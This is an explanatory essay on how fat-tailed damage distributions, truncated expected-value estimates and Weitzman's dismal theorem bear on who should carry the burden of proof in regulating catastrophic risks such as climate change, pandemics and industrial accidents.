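# Burden of proof for catastrophic risks with fat-tailed damages

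## Fat tails, averages and burdens of proof

Some activities, such as burning fossil fuels and experimenting on dangerous pathogens, carry a small chance of very large harm. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to allow such activities, and on what terms. This analysis compares the average harm an activity is expected to cause with the cost of preventing it. The method is unreliable when the worst outcomes are rare, enormous and hard to bound, because the average can then depend almost wholly on outcomes that nobody has observed. In those cases, the decision depends largely on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle the question.

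A regulator might have to decide whether to require a safeguard that costs $8 million a year and would prevent every accident at a group of industrial plants. The owners submit an estimate that accidents cost $5.1 million in an average year, which would make the safeguard not worth its price. Their analyst has left out the worst 1 in 1,000 years because nothing like them appears in fifty years of records. If the probability of a loss in this industry falls slowly enough as its size increases, including those years raises the average to $11 million, and the safeguard is worth its price. The regulator can't tell from the records which figure is right, since a year that bad has only about a 5% chance of occurring in any fifty-year period. Without that evidence, whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose. The regulator will impose the safeguard if the owners must show that the missing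 years don't matter, but the plants will run without it if the regulator must show that they do.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, noted that some of the climate models behind the U.S. government's social cost of carbon (its dollar estimate of the damage from emissions) left out extreme outcomes of warming. At that time, no public regulatory assessment had tried to put a value on mitigating pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. Phillips-Robins called this neglect a mistake, but also warned against the opposite mistake of demanding implausibly definite justifications for policies against catastrophe, when the evidence for such policies is always uncertain.

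### Expected value and the tail

The expected value of a harm is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1 million, so the expected value alone cannot distinguish between them. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore does not let evaluators substitute a favourable expected loss for a measure of the extremes. They may report a measure of the extremes only if they have a defensible loss distribution from which to compute it.

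The tail of a distribution is the part that covers the extreme outcomes. In a thin tail the chance of a loss falls at least exponentially as the loss grows. If each further $10 million makes a loss ten times less likely, for instance, the chance of losing more than $100 million is already one in ten billion. In a fat tail, extreme losses become rarer more slowly than that. The standard example is the power-law or Pareto tail, in which the chance of a loss larger than $x$ is

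$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a$$

where $m$ is the smallest loss to which the law applies and $a$ is the tail exponent. Doubling the loss divides its chance by $2^a$, however large the loss was to begin with. With $a = 3$ a loss twice as big is eight times rarer; with $a = 1$ it is only half as common. The smaller the exponent, the fatter the tail.

Economists do not agree on how slowly a tail must decline to count as fat. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used the broad definition just given. In his technical version, a tail is fat when the distribution's moment generating function (the average of $e^{tX}$, for positive $t$) is infinite. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the term has no accepted definition, and cited an older scheme in which thin tails belong to distributions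 with a finite range, medium tails fall exponentially and fat tails follow a power law. The normal bell curve is therefore thin for Weitzman and medium in the older scheme. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, is fat for Weitzman but not in the older scheme, because its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Nordhaus also complained that Weitzman defines fat tails by the same condition under which his main theorem holds, which makes the theorem's link to fat tails a tautology. Under both definitions, any distribution with an upper limit is thin, however remote the limit, which makes the label a poor guide to how real catastrophes behave.

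With a Pareto tail it is possible to work out exactly how much of the average comes from the worst events. The worst fraction $q$ of events begins at the loss $x$ for which $(m/x)^a = q$. Weighting every loss above $x$ by its probability and adding up gives the contribution of those events. Dividing by the whole average, which is $am/(a-1)$, leaves $(m/x)^{a-1}$, and substituting $q$ gives

$$\text{share of the average} = q^{\,1-1/a}$$

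*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey of the mathematics, derives the same formula for wealth. With an exponent of 1.1, roughly the value for the United States in its data, the richest 20% of people hold about 86% of the money. For catastrophes, the relevant fractions are much smaller than 20%.

| Tail | Average loss, in multiples of $m$ | Share from the worst 1 in 1,000 events | Share from the worst 1 in 1,000,000 |
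|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (thin), starting at zero | – | 0.8% | 0.0015% |
| Pareto, $a = 3$ | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Pareto, $a = 2$ | 2 | 3% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, $a = 1.5$ | 3 | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, $a = 1.1$ | 11 | 53% | 28% |
| Pareto, $a = 1$ or below | infinite | undefined | undefined |

A power law causes little trouble when its exponent is well above 1. At $a = 3$, an analyst who drops the worst 1 in 1,000 events loses about 1% of the average, hardly more than with an exponential tail. Dropping those events matters more as the exponent nears 1, and so do modest errors in the exponent. An analyst who uses 1.5 when the true value is 1.1 will estimate the average as $3m$ instead of $11m$. The industrial plants had such a tail, with $m$ at $1 million and $a$ at 1.1.

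At $a = 1$ the average becomes infinite. If losses are sorted into bands of $1–2 million, $2–4 million, $4–8 million and so on without end, each band is half as likely as the one before but its losses are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the average. When $a$ is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when the underlying distribution has an infinite one, the average of one set of records is no reliable guide to the average of the next. Three of the survey's twelve fitted distributions have infinite averages. The tail exponent is about 0.94 for American family names, measured by how many people bear them, about 0.83 for solar flares, and about 0.80 for the 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries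 that fought (the survey's table lists a differently defined exponent, larger by one). With an exponent of 0.80, the largest war in a record ten times as long should typically be about eighteen times as severe, so a long quiet record is weak reassurance.

### Who must prove, how strongly, and what happens meanwhile

People arguing over whether a danger is "proven" tend not to distinguish between the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the rule that applies until the question is settled.

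The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a disabled child's schooling, the hearing judge had found the evidence close. The judge first placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district, then ruled for the parents after a higher court shifted the burden to the district. Weitzman's claim that whoever leaves out the tail must justify doing so also assigns the burden. How strong that justification must be is a separate question.

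The standard of proof is a separate matter and sets how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to succeed. Ordinary civil cases in the United States require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not, and a few kinds of case require "clear and convincing" evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about overtime pay, the employer bore the burden throughout and the parties disputed only which of these standards applied. The Court chose the lower one, partly because it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. Equal division is reasonable when a mistake either way does about the same harm. With catastrophic risks the harms are often unequal, which is a reason to consider a stricter standard for claims of safety, though wrongly blocking a technology also causes losses, which can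 be large too.

In drug regulation, the burden of proof has stayed on companies while the amount of evidence they need has fallen. According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority in 1962 to require that companies prove their drugs safe and effective by "substantial evidence", which the agency took to mean two adequate clinical trials. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial with confirmatory evidence would now be the default. The statutory test did not change. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls this a shift of policy under a power the agency had held since 1997.

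Suppose two regulators consider the same chemical compound. One company wants to sell it as a drug and must first prove it safe. Another already sells it as a cleaning solvent, and the regulator can restrict those sales only by proving the compound dangerous. The solvent rule follows the ordinary legal default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the status quo. Both regulators would accept a death rate of up to 1 in 10,000 users, and both have the same study, in which 3,000 people used the compound and none died. A study of that size would record no deaths 74% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, and 22% of the time if the rate were five times higher. So the study establishes neither that the compound is safe enough nor that it is too dangerous. The compound therefore can't be sold as a drug but can still be sold as a solvent, because in each case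 the party with the burden of proof has failed to meet it.

The example also includes interim rules, which determine what happens until a decision is made. Patients cannot buy the drug while the agency reviews it, but customers can keep buying the solvent while the other regulator investigates. The interim rule usually follows the burden of proof, but it does not have to. A legislature could suspend sales of the solvent while leaving the regulator to prove harm, or let the drug maker sell provisionally while it collects its proof. Under the statute at issue in *Schaffer*, a child is to remain in the current school placement while a hearing is pending, whichever side has the burden.

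For fat-tailed risks, a rule that is supposed to hold only until the evidence is in can amount to the final decision. A larger study could settle the solvent question in a few years, but settling by observation how bad the worst year in a thousand will be takes many centuries of records. In *Schaffer*, the Supreme Court observed that very few cases are evenly balanced, which implies that the burden of proof seldom decides the outcome. That is plausible for school placements, where witnesses can describe the child and the classroom. It is less plausible for disputes about events outside all experience, where inconclusive evidence is closer to the norm.

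### Three kinds of worst case

How hard it is to meet a burden of proof depends on what is known about the largest possible loss. Losses may have a known limit, a limit that nobody can determine, or no limit.

A pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC with more than 1,000 deaths each and found a tail so fat that, on the raw numbers, the average death toll appears infinite. The world's population, 7.7 billion when they wrote, rules that out. But no recorded pandemic came anywhere near that limit, so the data cannot distinguish a tail that stops there from one that never stops. Using a method from their earlier paper, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015), they stretched the scale of deaths so that the limit moved to infinity, fitted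 a power law to the stretched data, and converted the result back. The fit gave a tail exponent of about 0.62. For pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the estimated average death toll was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million from averaging the historical tolls.

The estimate is imprecise. Cirillo and Taleb report the inverse of the exponent as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so the value of 1 that separates finite from infinite averages is little more than one standard error away. Still, the tail remained fat when they randomly altered each death toll by up to 20%. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds a similar gap for war deaths, with the average that allows for the limit almost three times the recorded one at the lower thresholds. Knowing the limit makes it possible to compute an average, but the result depends on that limit. In Cirillo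 and Taleb's formula, doubling the world's population would raise the expected toll of a large pandemic by roughly 30%, even if the record of past epidemics were unchanged.

Weitzman used climate damage as his example of a loss with no known upper limit. From 22 published studies, plus an allowance for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, he adopted working figures of a 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, and doubted that anyone could honestly name an upper bound for an experiment the planet had never undergone. He worried less about asteroids, because orbits and past collisions establish how often large ones strike. Nordhaus replied that evidence from ancient climates sets a secure, though rather high, upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide.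 If Nordhaus is right, part of the burden can be met, but someone would still have to establish an upper limit on damage.

In a recent example from insurance, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) states that the largest loss from the failure of an AI model shared by many firms is "unbounded in the limit", because the pool of exposed parties is large and growing. The pool is finite on any given day, but the insurer cannot say in advance how large it will be on the day the model fails.

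An unlimited loss usually comes from how an analyst values outcomes, since deaths and dollars on one planet are finite at any given time. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero but could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under a welfare formula that economists commonly use, zero consumption can have a value of minus infinity, and society should then pay the $10 trillion however small the chance of impact, even at one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic and suggested treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. That change makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends on a judgement about how bad the end of consumption would be. Without the change, the expected loss is not finite, and neither side in a dispute can meet a burden of proof by estimating it better.

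## How an expected-value estimate loses its tail

Sometimes an expected-value estimate looks reasonable only because the analyst has left out the outcomes that would have made it large. This problem is more common than an infinite average and easier to overlook. Such an estimate is called truncated, meaning that it is computed without the outcomes beyond some size or below some probability. Analysts seldom truncate an estimate on purpose. They usually lose the tail through a routine modelling choice that would do little harm if the tail were thin.

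### Cutoffs and thin-tailed inputs

The most visible of these choices is a de minimis cutoff, a probability below which the analyst treats a risk as zero. Phillips-Robins described such thresholds as not unusual in some U.S. agencies, and proposed guidance against ignoring a risk only because it falls below one. A cutoff saves work and loses almost no accuracy when the tail is thin, but when the tail is fat, even a very low cutoff can discard a lot of the average damage. With a tail exponent of 1.1, for example, a cutoff of 1 in a billion removes 15% of it.

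How the analyst divides a risk also matters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion is well above a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. But if the analyst lists twenty separate ways the explosion could happen, each with a chance of 1 in 200,000, each falls below the cutoff and the explosion disappears from the estimate.

Sometimes the data behind an estimate have already had their tail cut off. The studies behind Weitzman's 2009 warming figures estimated climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He noticed that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had adjusted one set of published curves so that each gave zero probability to anything above 10°C, which lowered his averages. Weitzman argued that an economist can promise that cutting the tail at a certain point leaves an accurate approximation for a thin-tailed risk, but not in general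 for a fat-tailed one.

An estimate can also lose its tail without an explicit cutoff, through the inputs to a simulation. Economists often handle uncertainty about climate policy by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw each uncertain number at random from a probability distribution, run the model, repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and average the results. According to Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), they usually take the equations as known and vary only the numbers in them. If the input distributions then make an extreme outcome practically impossible, the simulation will almost never produce it.

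Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, fitted three distributions to the same two assumptions, a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C was 1.4% with a Pareto tail, 0.1% with a lognormal and 0.00007% with a bell curve. A simulation would therefore exceed 10°C about 14 times per 1,000 runs with the Pareto distribution, but less than once per million runs on average with the bell curve. Extra runs make the average more precise for the chosen distribution, but they don't test the choice of distribution. Pindyck knew of no data that could be used to test whether the distribution of warming over the next century is fat-tailed or thin-tailed.

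### Short records

An analyst who avoids assumptions and averages the historical record can also lose the tail. Suppose the industrial plants have kept records for 100 years. With a tail exponent of 1.1 and a smallest annual loss of $1 million, the 1-in-100 loss is about $66 million, and years worse than that contribute about 66% of the $11 million average. The record will contain one such year on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the recorded losses will average about $3.8 million, roughly a third of the true average.

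Longer records help less than one might expect. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, simulated 1,000 losses from a power law with an exponent of 0.8 and an upper limit of 100 million. The true average was 5,940, but the sample average was 3,516. When they repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the mean of the sample averages was 5,882, so the method is about right over many samples. But a regulator has only one record, and with a tail like this, most records give an average that is too low, and a few give one that is far too high.

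Claims that a danger has receded face the same difficulty. In the data used in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, wars with more than 5 million casualties are on average 93 years apart, and the gaps typically differ from that average by more than a century. Sixty years without such a war is therefore weak evidence that wars of this size have become less likely.

### Damages beyond the data

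Even an analyst with the right probabilities for extreme events can lose the tail by undervaluing the harm they would do. Climate economists estimate harm with a damage function, a formula that converts a rise in temperature into a loss of consumption. The most common form is quadratic. Weitzman took the version in Nordhaus's DICE model, in which the fraction of consumption left after $T$ degrees of warming is

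$$C_Q(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/20.46)^2}$$

He compared it with an alternative that has one more term:

$$C_R(T) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/20.46)^2 + (T/6.081)^{6.754}}$$

The extra term is tiny at low levels of warming but very large at high ones. Weitzman chose its two parameters so that half of consumption would remain at 6°C of warming and 1% at 12°C.

| Warming | Consumption lost, quadratic | Consumption lost, Weitzman's alternative |
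|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |
| 18°C | 44% | 99.9% |

Data on mild warming could hardly distinguish between the two formulas. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, notes that economists chose the standard forms because damages should rise faster than temperature and the formulas are easy to work with, and that nobody has offered a deeper scientific reason for their shape. Even the better empirical work compares a country's output in warmer and cooler years of recent decades, which reveals little about a planet 6°C hotter. Nordhaus did not use his formula to project beyond 6°C, but Weitzman deliberately did, to show what happens when others extend it that far. Weitzman didn't claim his own version was right, and wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

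The choice can determine the whole policy result. Weitzman's base case supposes that consumption grows by 2% a year and that all the damage arrives at once, 150 years from now. He set relative risk aversion ($\eta$), the number that says how steeply the value of extra consumption rises as consumption falls, at 3. The risk is then as bad as a permanent cut in consumption, starting today, to the fraction

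$$\hat{C} = \left(1 - e^{-6} + e^{-6}\,E[C^{-2}]\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $E[C^{-2}]$ is the average of one over the square of the consumption left. The factor $e^{-6}$, about 0.0025, is the small weight that the years after the damage receive. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 12°C and otherwise no damage at all. Under the quadratic formula, one over the square of the remaining consumption is 1.8 at 12°C, and the risk is worth giving up about 0.001% of consumption to avoid. Under the alternative it is 10,000, and the risk is worth giving up about 10%. A disagreement about a temperature nobody has experienced changes the answer by a factor of roughly ten thousand, despite an interest rate of 6%. Weitzman's own calculations have an arbitrary limit too, since he counted any warming beyond 18°C as exactly 18°C.

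### Harms without a price

Analysts sometimes leave out a scenario because they can't put a defensible value on it. An expected value is a sum, so a missing scenario counts as zero. If experts put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 and its cost anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, it should add between $1 million and $100 million to the expected loss. An analyst who finds that range too wide to use, and mentions the disaster only in the text, has in effect added zero, which is below the experts' lowest estimate.

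The U.S. social cost of carbon is one example. In 2010 an interagency working group averaged the results of three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE. According to Frank, only PAGE used probabilities to represent uncertainty about damages, and it had a separate component for catastrophes. DICE included an allowance for catastrophes drawn from a survey of experts, but its formula ruled out a total loss. The group also published the 95th percentile of the combined results at a 3% discount rate to indicate worse-than-expected outcomes. But a percentile doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If damages have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.1, the worst 5% of outcomes account for 76% of the average.

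The group decided against using Weitzman's fat-tailed approach because economists disagreed about when it applied and its results were very sensitive to assumptions. Frank answers that both complaints are true of every model the group used.

In a 2011 study that Frank discusses, Dietz ran PAGE with a fat-tailed treatment of catastrophe, allowing losses of up to 99% of consumption. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from $224 to $445, depending on the emissions path and on how he valued future consumption. The working group's corresponding PAGE figure was about $43, though Frank warns that the two are not strictly comparable because the group used higher discount rates. In the $224 case, the 5th percentile was $4 and the 95th was $335, so someone who looked only at the lower half of the results could not have inferred the average.

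The gap between models comes partly from the evidence modellers use for the damage function. *Few and not so far between*, a meta-analysis of climate damage estimates, found that counting the same estimates twice and leaving out relevant variables had made damages appear to rise too slowly with temperature. Its preferred damage function, used in the 2013 version of DICE, raised the social cost of carbon for 2015 three- to four-fold. The size of the correction depended heavily on how speculative estimates for warming above 4°C were treated, so better statistics can improve the middle of a damage function without settling its upper end.

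In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14154 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to avoid putting a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions except where a statute plainly requires it. A cost-benefit total that follows this guidance leaves out all climate damage, whether mild or catastrophic. This is the same as pricing emissions at zero, which a federal appeals court had refused to accept in 2008.

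### Estimating the tail from the largest losses

The usual statistical repair for a short record is to stop averaging the losses and estimate the tail exponent instead. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, justifies fitting a standard family of curves to the losses above a high threshold, because for a wide range of distributions the far tail takes approximately that form. The simplest tool is the Hill estimator. The analyst takes the $k$ largest losses, $X_1$ down to $X_k$, and calculates

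$$\hat{a} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_j}{X_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The sum measures how far the largest losses spread above the smallest of the group, so a wide spread gives a low exponent, which means a fat tail. If the five largest losses are $100 million, $50 million, $30 million, $20 million and $15 million, the estimated exponent is 1.22. Five losses are far too few for real use, but they show that the largest loss affects the exponent less than it affects the average. If the largest loss had been $200 million, the average would have risen by almost half, while the exponent would have fallen only to 1.05.

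*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends using the tail exponent as a guide because it is less noisy than the observed average. Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts in the war data, repeating this 100,000 times, and the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of cases.

The problem appears when the analyst converts the exponent back into an average. For a Pareto tail that starts at $15 million, the average is $15 million times $a/(a-1)$. An exponent of 1.22 gives about $82 million and an exponent of 1.05 gives about $333 million, so one changed observation quadruples the estimate. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of $k$, the number of large losses. With 50 large losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, which includes exponents of 1 or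 less, where the average is infinite. If the estimate stayed at 1.1, the analyst would need about 465 large losses to exclude those exponents. If the tail is the top 5% of the record, that means more than 9,000 losses in all.

The analyst also has to decide where the tail begins. The usual procedure, described in Chen and Wang's review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), is to plot the estimate for many values of $k$ and look for a stretch where it barely changes. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimated exponent levels off at about 0.85. For some data, including a well-known series on AT&T's share price, no stable stretch exists. The estimate can also go wrong when one loss makes the next more likely, as often happens in financial markets.

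Exponents near or below 1 are common in the studies that Chen and Wang collected. They range from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyber incidents. An analyst with data like these who reports a finite average without explaining why has probably imposed a limit somewhere.

### Infinite averages and remote limits

Banks faced this problem with operational risk, the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include rogue trading and computer failures. In 2004 the economist Moscadelli analysed about 47,000 such losses from 89 banks, divided into eight lines of business, and estimated tail exponents below 1 for six of them. Only two of the six were significantly below 1 at the 95% level according to Chen and Wang, or three according to Cirillo and Taleb. But a single business line with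 an exponent below 1 has an infinite average loss, which makes the average for the whole bank infinite.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined what such data would mean for how banks set aside capital. They called one consequence the "one loss causes ruin" problem, because a single loss can wipe out all the capital a bank holds against it.

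Diversification can increase risk when the average loss is infinite. Suppose two banks with independent losses agree to split them equally. Each then loses more than a large amount $x$ when their combined loss exceeds $2x$, which in a fat tail nearly always means that one bank's own loss exceeded $2x$. The chance of this is about $2 \times 2^{-a}$ times the chance that a bank loses more than $x$ without sharing, where $a$ is the tail exponent. Sharing therefore halves the risk when $a$ is 2, but raises it by about 15% when $a$ is 0.8, where the average is infinite.

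To avoid an infinite average, Moscadelli reported the median loss among the worst cases, which is always finite. But a median, like any percentile, does not change if the losses above it become ten times larger, so it leaves out the part of the tail that made the average infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb start from the fact that a bank cannot lose more than it is worth. The "shadow mean" is the average that their method recovers for a loss with a very high but finite limit, the approach behind their estimate for pandemics. If losses lie between a lower threshold $L$ and an upper limit $H$, they replace each loss $Y$ with

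$$Z = L - H\,\ln\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right)$$

The transformation leaves small losses almost unchanged and stretches larger ones progressively more. For a bank worth $100 billion, with $L$ close to zero, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion, $50 billion becomes $69 billion, and $99 billion becomes $461 billion. A loss of the full $100 billion moves to infinity. After fitting a power law to the stretched losses, the analyst reverses the formula to get a distribution that stops at $H$.

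*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* scales past conflicts to today's population and gives a shadow mean of 36.9 million casualties for wars with more than 145,000 casualties. The plain average of the recorded figures is 17.7 million. In the simulation with a true average of 5,940, the single sample averaged 3,516 and the shadow mean was 5,922. The simulation was a favourable test because the losses followed a power law and the limit was known.

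In real cases, the limit has a moderate effect on the estimate when the exponent is below 1. Halving the limit, which was the bank's value, from 100 billion to 50 billion lowered the estimated average of the worst 1% of corporate finance losses by 13%. A larger danger is that the power law may not hold between the largest recorded loss and the limit, where there are no observations. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results.

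The appropriate limit also depends on whose losses are being estimated. Cirillo and Taleb say that their figures cover losses to the bank but not those that spread through the financial system. After bankruptcy, further losses don't affect the bank's owners, but other people still bear them. A company that caps its estimate of harm at its own value can therefore be right about its own risk and still give a regulator a truncated estimate.

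### What a modeller should disclose

All of these repairs still require judgement about outcomes beyond the data, so readers need to know what judgements went into an estimate. Modellers should at least state where the estimate stops, whether in probability, temperature or money, and how much of the average would lie beyond that point under other plausible tails. They should also report the range of the data behind a damage function. They should give unpriced scenarios a range, however wide, or at least list them beside the total as exclusions. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies give qualitative reasons alongside their numbers when a decision depends on very small probabilities of very large harms. Weitzman went further, suggesting that climate economists might help most by stressing that their estimates could be arbitrarily inaccurate, depending on what they assumed about the tail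 and where they cut it off.

Frank argues that disclosure alone is not enough. He relies on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner illustrated it in 1953 with a scientist who should demand stronger evidence that a batch of drugs is sound than that a batch of belt buckles is, because a mistake about the drugs does more harm. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could avoid such value judgements by reporting probabilities and letting officials decide. Later philosophers answered that the probabilities themselves depend on choices the evidence does not settle, such as what shape to give the tail, and that officials often can't interpret a full account of those choices.

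Frank applies this to climate economics. If the evidence permits both a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis, an economist advising a government should consider what happens if each is wrong. Too much pessimism would cost present and near-future generations a fairly well-known and manageable amount of money, while too much optimism could contribute to a catastrophe. Frank concludes that economists who leave out the tail may be failing in an ethical duty, even if their models are scientifically respectable. He accepts that the argument is weakest where it treats models as simply permissible or impermissible. If the thin-tailed model has better support, the adviser must weigh accuracy against caution, and Frank offers no rule for doing that.

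Padding every estimate for safety also misleads. Multiplying five inputs that are each padded by 50% gives a result 7.6 times too high, and an official who sees only the final number can't tell how much of it is evidence. If analysts of different risks pad by different amounts, money will go to the risks with the most cautious analysts. Frank considers an extreme case, in which society pays almost without limit to avoid a very improbable disaster, and argues that a ceiling on the value of avoiding catastrophe would prevent it. That ceiling would not correct smaller distortions.

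A fatter tail can also produce a less cautious answer. Pindyck compared an exponential and a Pareto distribution that give nearly the same chance, about 10%, of warming above 4.5°C. He measured the benefit of limiting warming by the value of an extra unit of consumption, which rises as warming makes people poorer, and he capped that value. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and a cap that takes effect at 15°C, his formulas give an average value of 17.0 for the Pareto distribution and 13.0 for the exponential, where 1 is the value without warming. If the cap takes effect at 8°C, the averages are 11.0 for the Pareto and 12.2 for the exponential. The order reverses because the Pareto distribution has more probability at extreme warming but less at moderate warming, and the lower cap reduces how much extreme warming adds to the average.

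Frank is right that someone has to choose, and that the choice has ethical consequences. But an adviser who builds caution into the estimate makes that choice for whoever sets the burden of proof. For most fat-tailed risks, the adviser could leave the choice to the decision-maker by reporting a few extra figures. The analyst for the industrial plants could report the lower average, state that it excludes the worst 1 in 1,000 years, and add that including those years would more than double the average if the tail exponent is 1.1. If the regulator then wants a safety margin, it can add one openly and defend its size.

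## Weitzman's dismal theorem and its shift of the burden

In 2009 Weitzman argued that for some risks, no amount of data can settle whether an estimate has left out the tail. He called this result the dismal theorem and drew from it a claim about who bears the burden of proof in climate economics. His critics accept the mathematics but dispute the assumptions behind it and what demands it justifies.

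### Learning about an unknown scale

The model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption equals 1, and $C$ stands for future consumption after climate damage. Weitzman asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee the future one extra unit. That depends on how poor the future turns out to be. If relative risk aversion is constant at $\eta$, an extra unit is worth $C^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 2$, it is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it. The price of the guaranteed unit is the average of that value,

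$$E[M] = \beta\,E[C^{-\eta}] = \beta\,E[e^{-\eta Y}]$$

where $Y$ is the natural logarithm of $C$, and $\beta$, which is at most 1, discounts the welfare of people who live later.

Suppose first that $Y$ follows a bell curve and that the analyst knows both its mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s$. The price is then finite:

$$E[M] = \beta\,\exp\left(-\eta\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 s^2\right)$$

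The difficulty begins when the analyst doesn't know $s$, which sets the scale of possible harm. A larger $s$ makes both very bad and very good futures more likely. In the climate example, $s$ loosely represents climate sensitivity. Weitzman called this kind of ignorance structural uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the probability distribution itself and not only about which outcome it will produce.

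A Bayesian analyst gives every possible value of $s$ a starting weight and revises the weights as evidence comes in. Weitzman made the starting weights proportional to $s^{-k}$. A larger $k$ puts less weight on large scales, and he read it as the strength of prior knowledge. The evidence consists of $n$ past observations of $Y$, which he suggested thinking of as the findings of $n$ studies. If $v$ is their average squared distance from $\mu$, the revised weight on each $s$ is proportional to

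$$s^{-(n+k)}\,\exp\left(-\frac{nv}{2s^2}\right)$$

To predict the next outcome, the analyst averages the bell curves for all values of $s$, using these weights. The result is

$$f(y) \propto \left[1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{nv}\right]^{-(n+k)/2}$$

This is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but its tail follows a power law with exponent $n+k-1$, because some of the bell curves in the average are very wide. If $k$ is 1 and the analyst has ten observations, an outcome five standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under a bell curve. With a hundred observations, the chance is about 1 in 800,000. More knowledge thins the tail, but no finite amount makes the distribution a bell curve again.

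As $Y$ falls, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially, while the probability of such a low $Y$ shrinks only as a power. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power, so the price is infinite for every finite $n$. Weitzman showed that this happens at any positive level of relative risk aversion and for a wide range of starting distributions, including some that would rule out unlimited losses if $s$ were known. He built on the work of Michael Schwarz, who proved in 1999 that an unknown scale generally produces a power-law tail, and John Geweke, who showed in 2001 that such a tail can make expected utility infinite.

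### A floor under consumption

The price is infinite only if consumption can fall to zero. With $n + k = 101$ and $\eta = 2$, for example, exponential growth does not overtake the power law until consumption drops below a billionth of a billionth of today's level. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, $D$, which represents death or the end of civilisation.

He set the floor by analogy with the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of dying. Estimates put it at very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would therefore want about $400 to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Weitzman wrote $\lambda$ for the corresponding rate at which a society would trade consumption against the risk of its own end. If death has a utility of zero, the floor is

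$$D = \left[1 + (\eta - 1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\eta-1)}$$

With $\eta = 2$ this is $1/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is 100, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thought $\lambda$ should be much higher for the end of civilisation, such as 1,000, which lowers the floor to about 0.1%.

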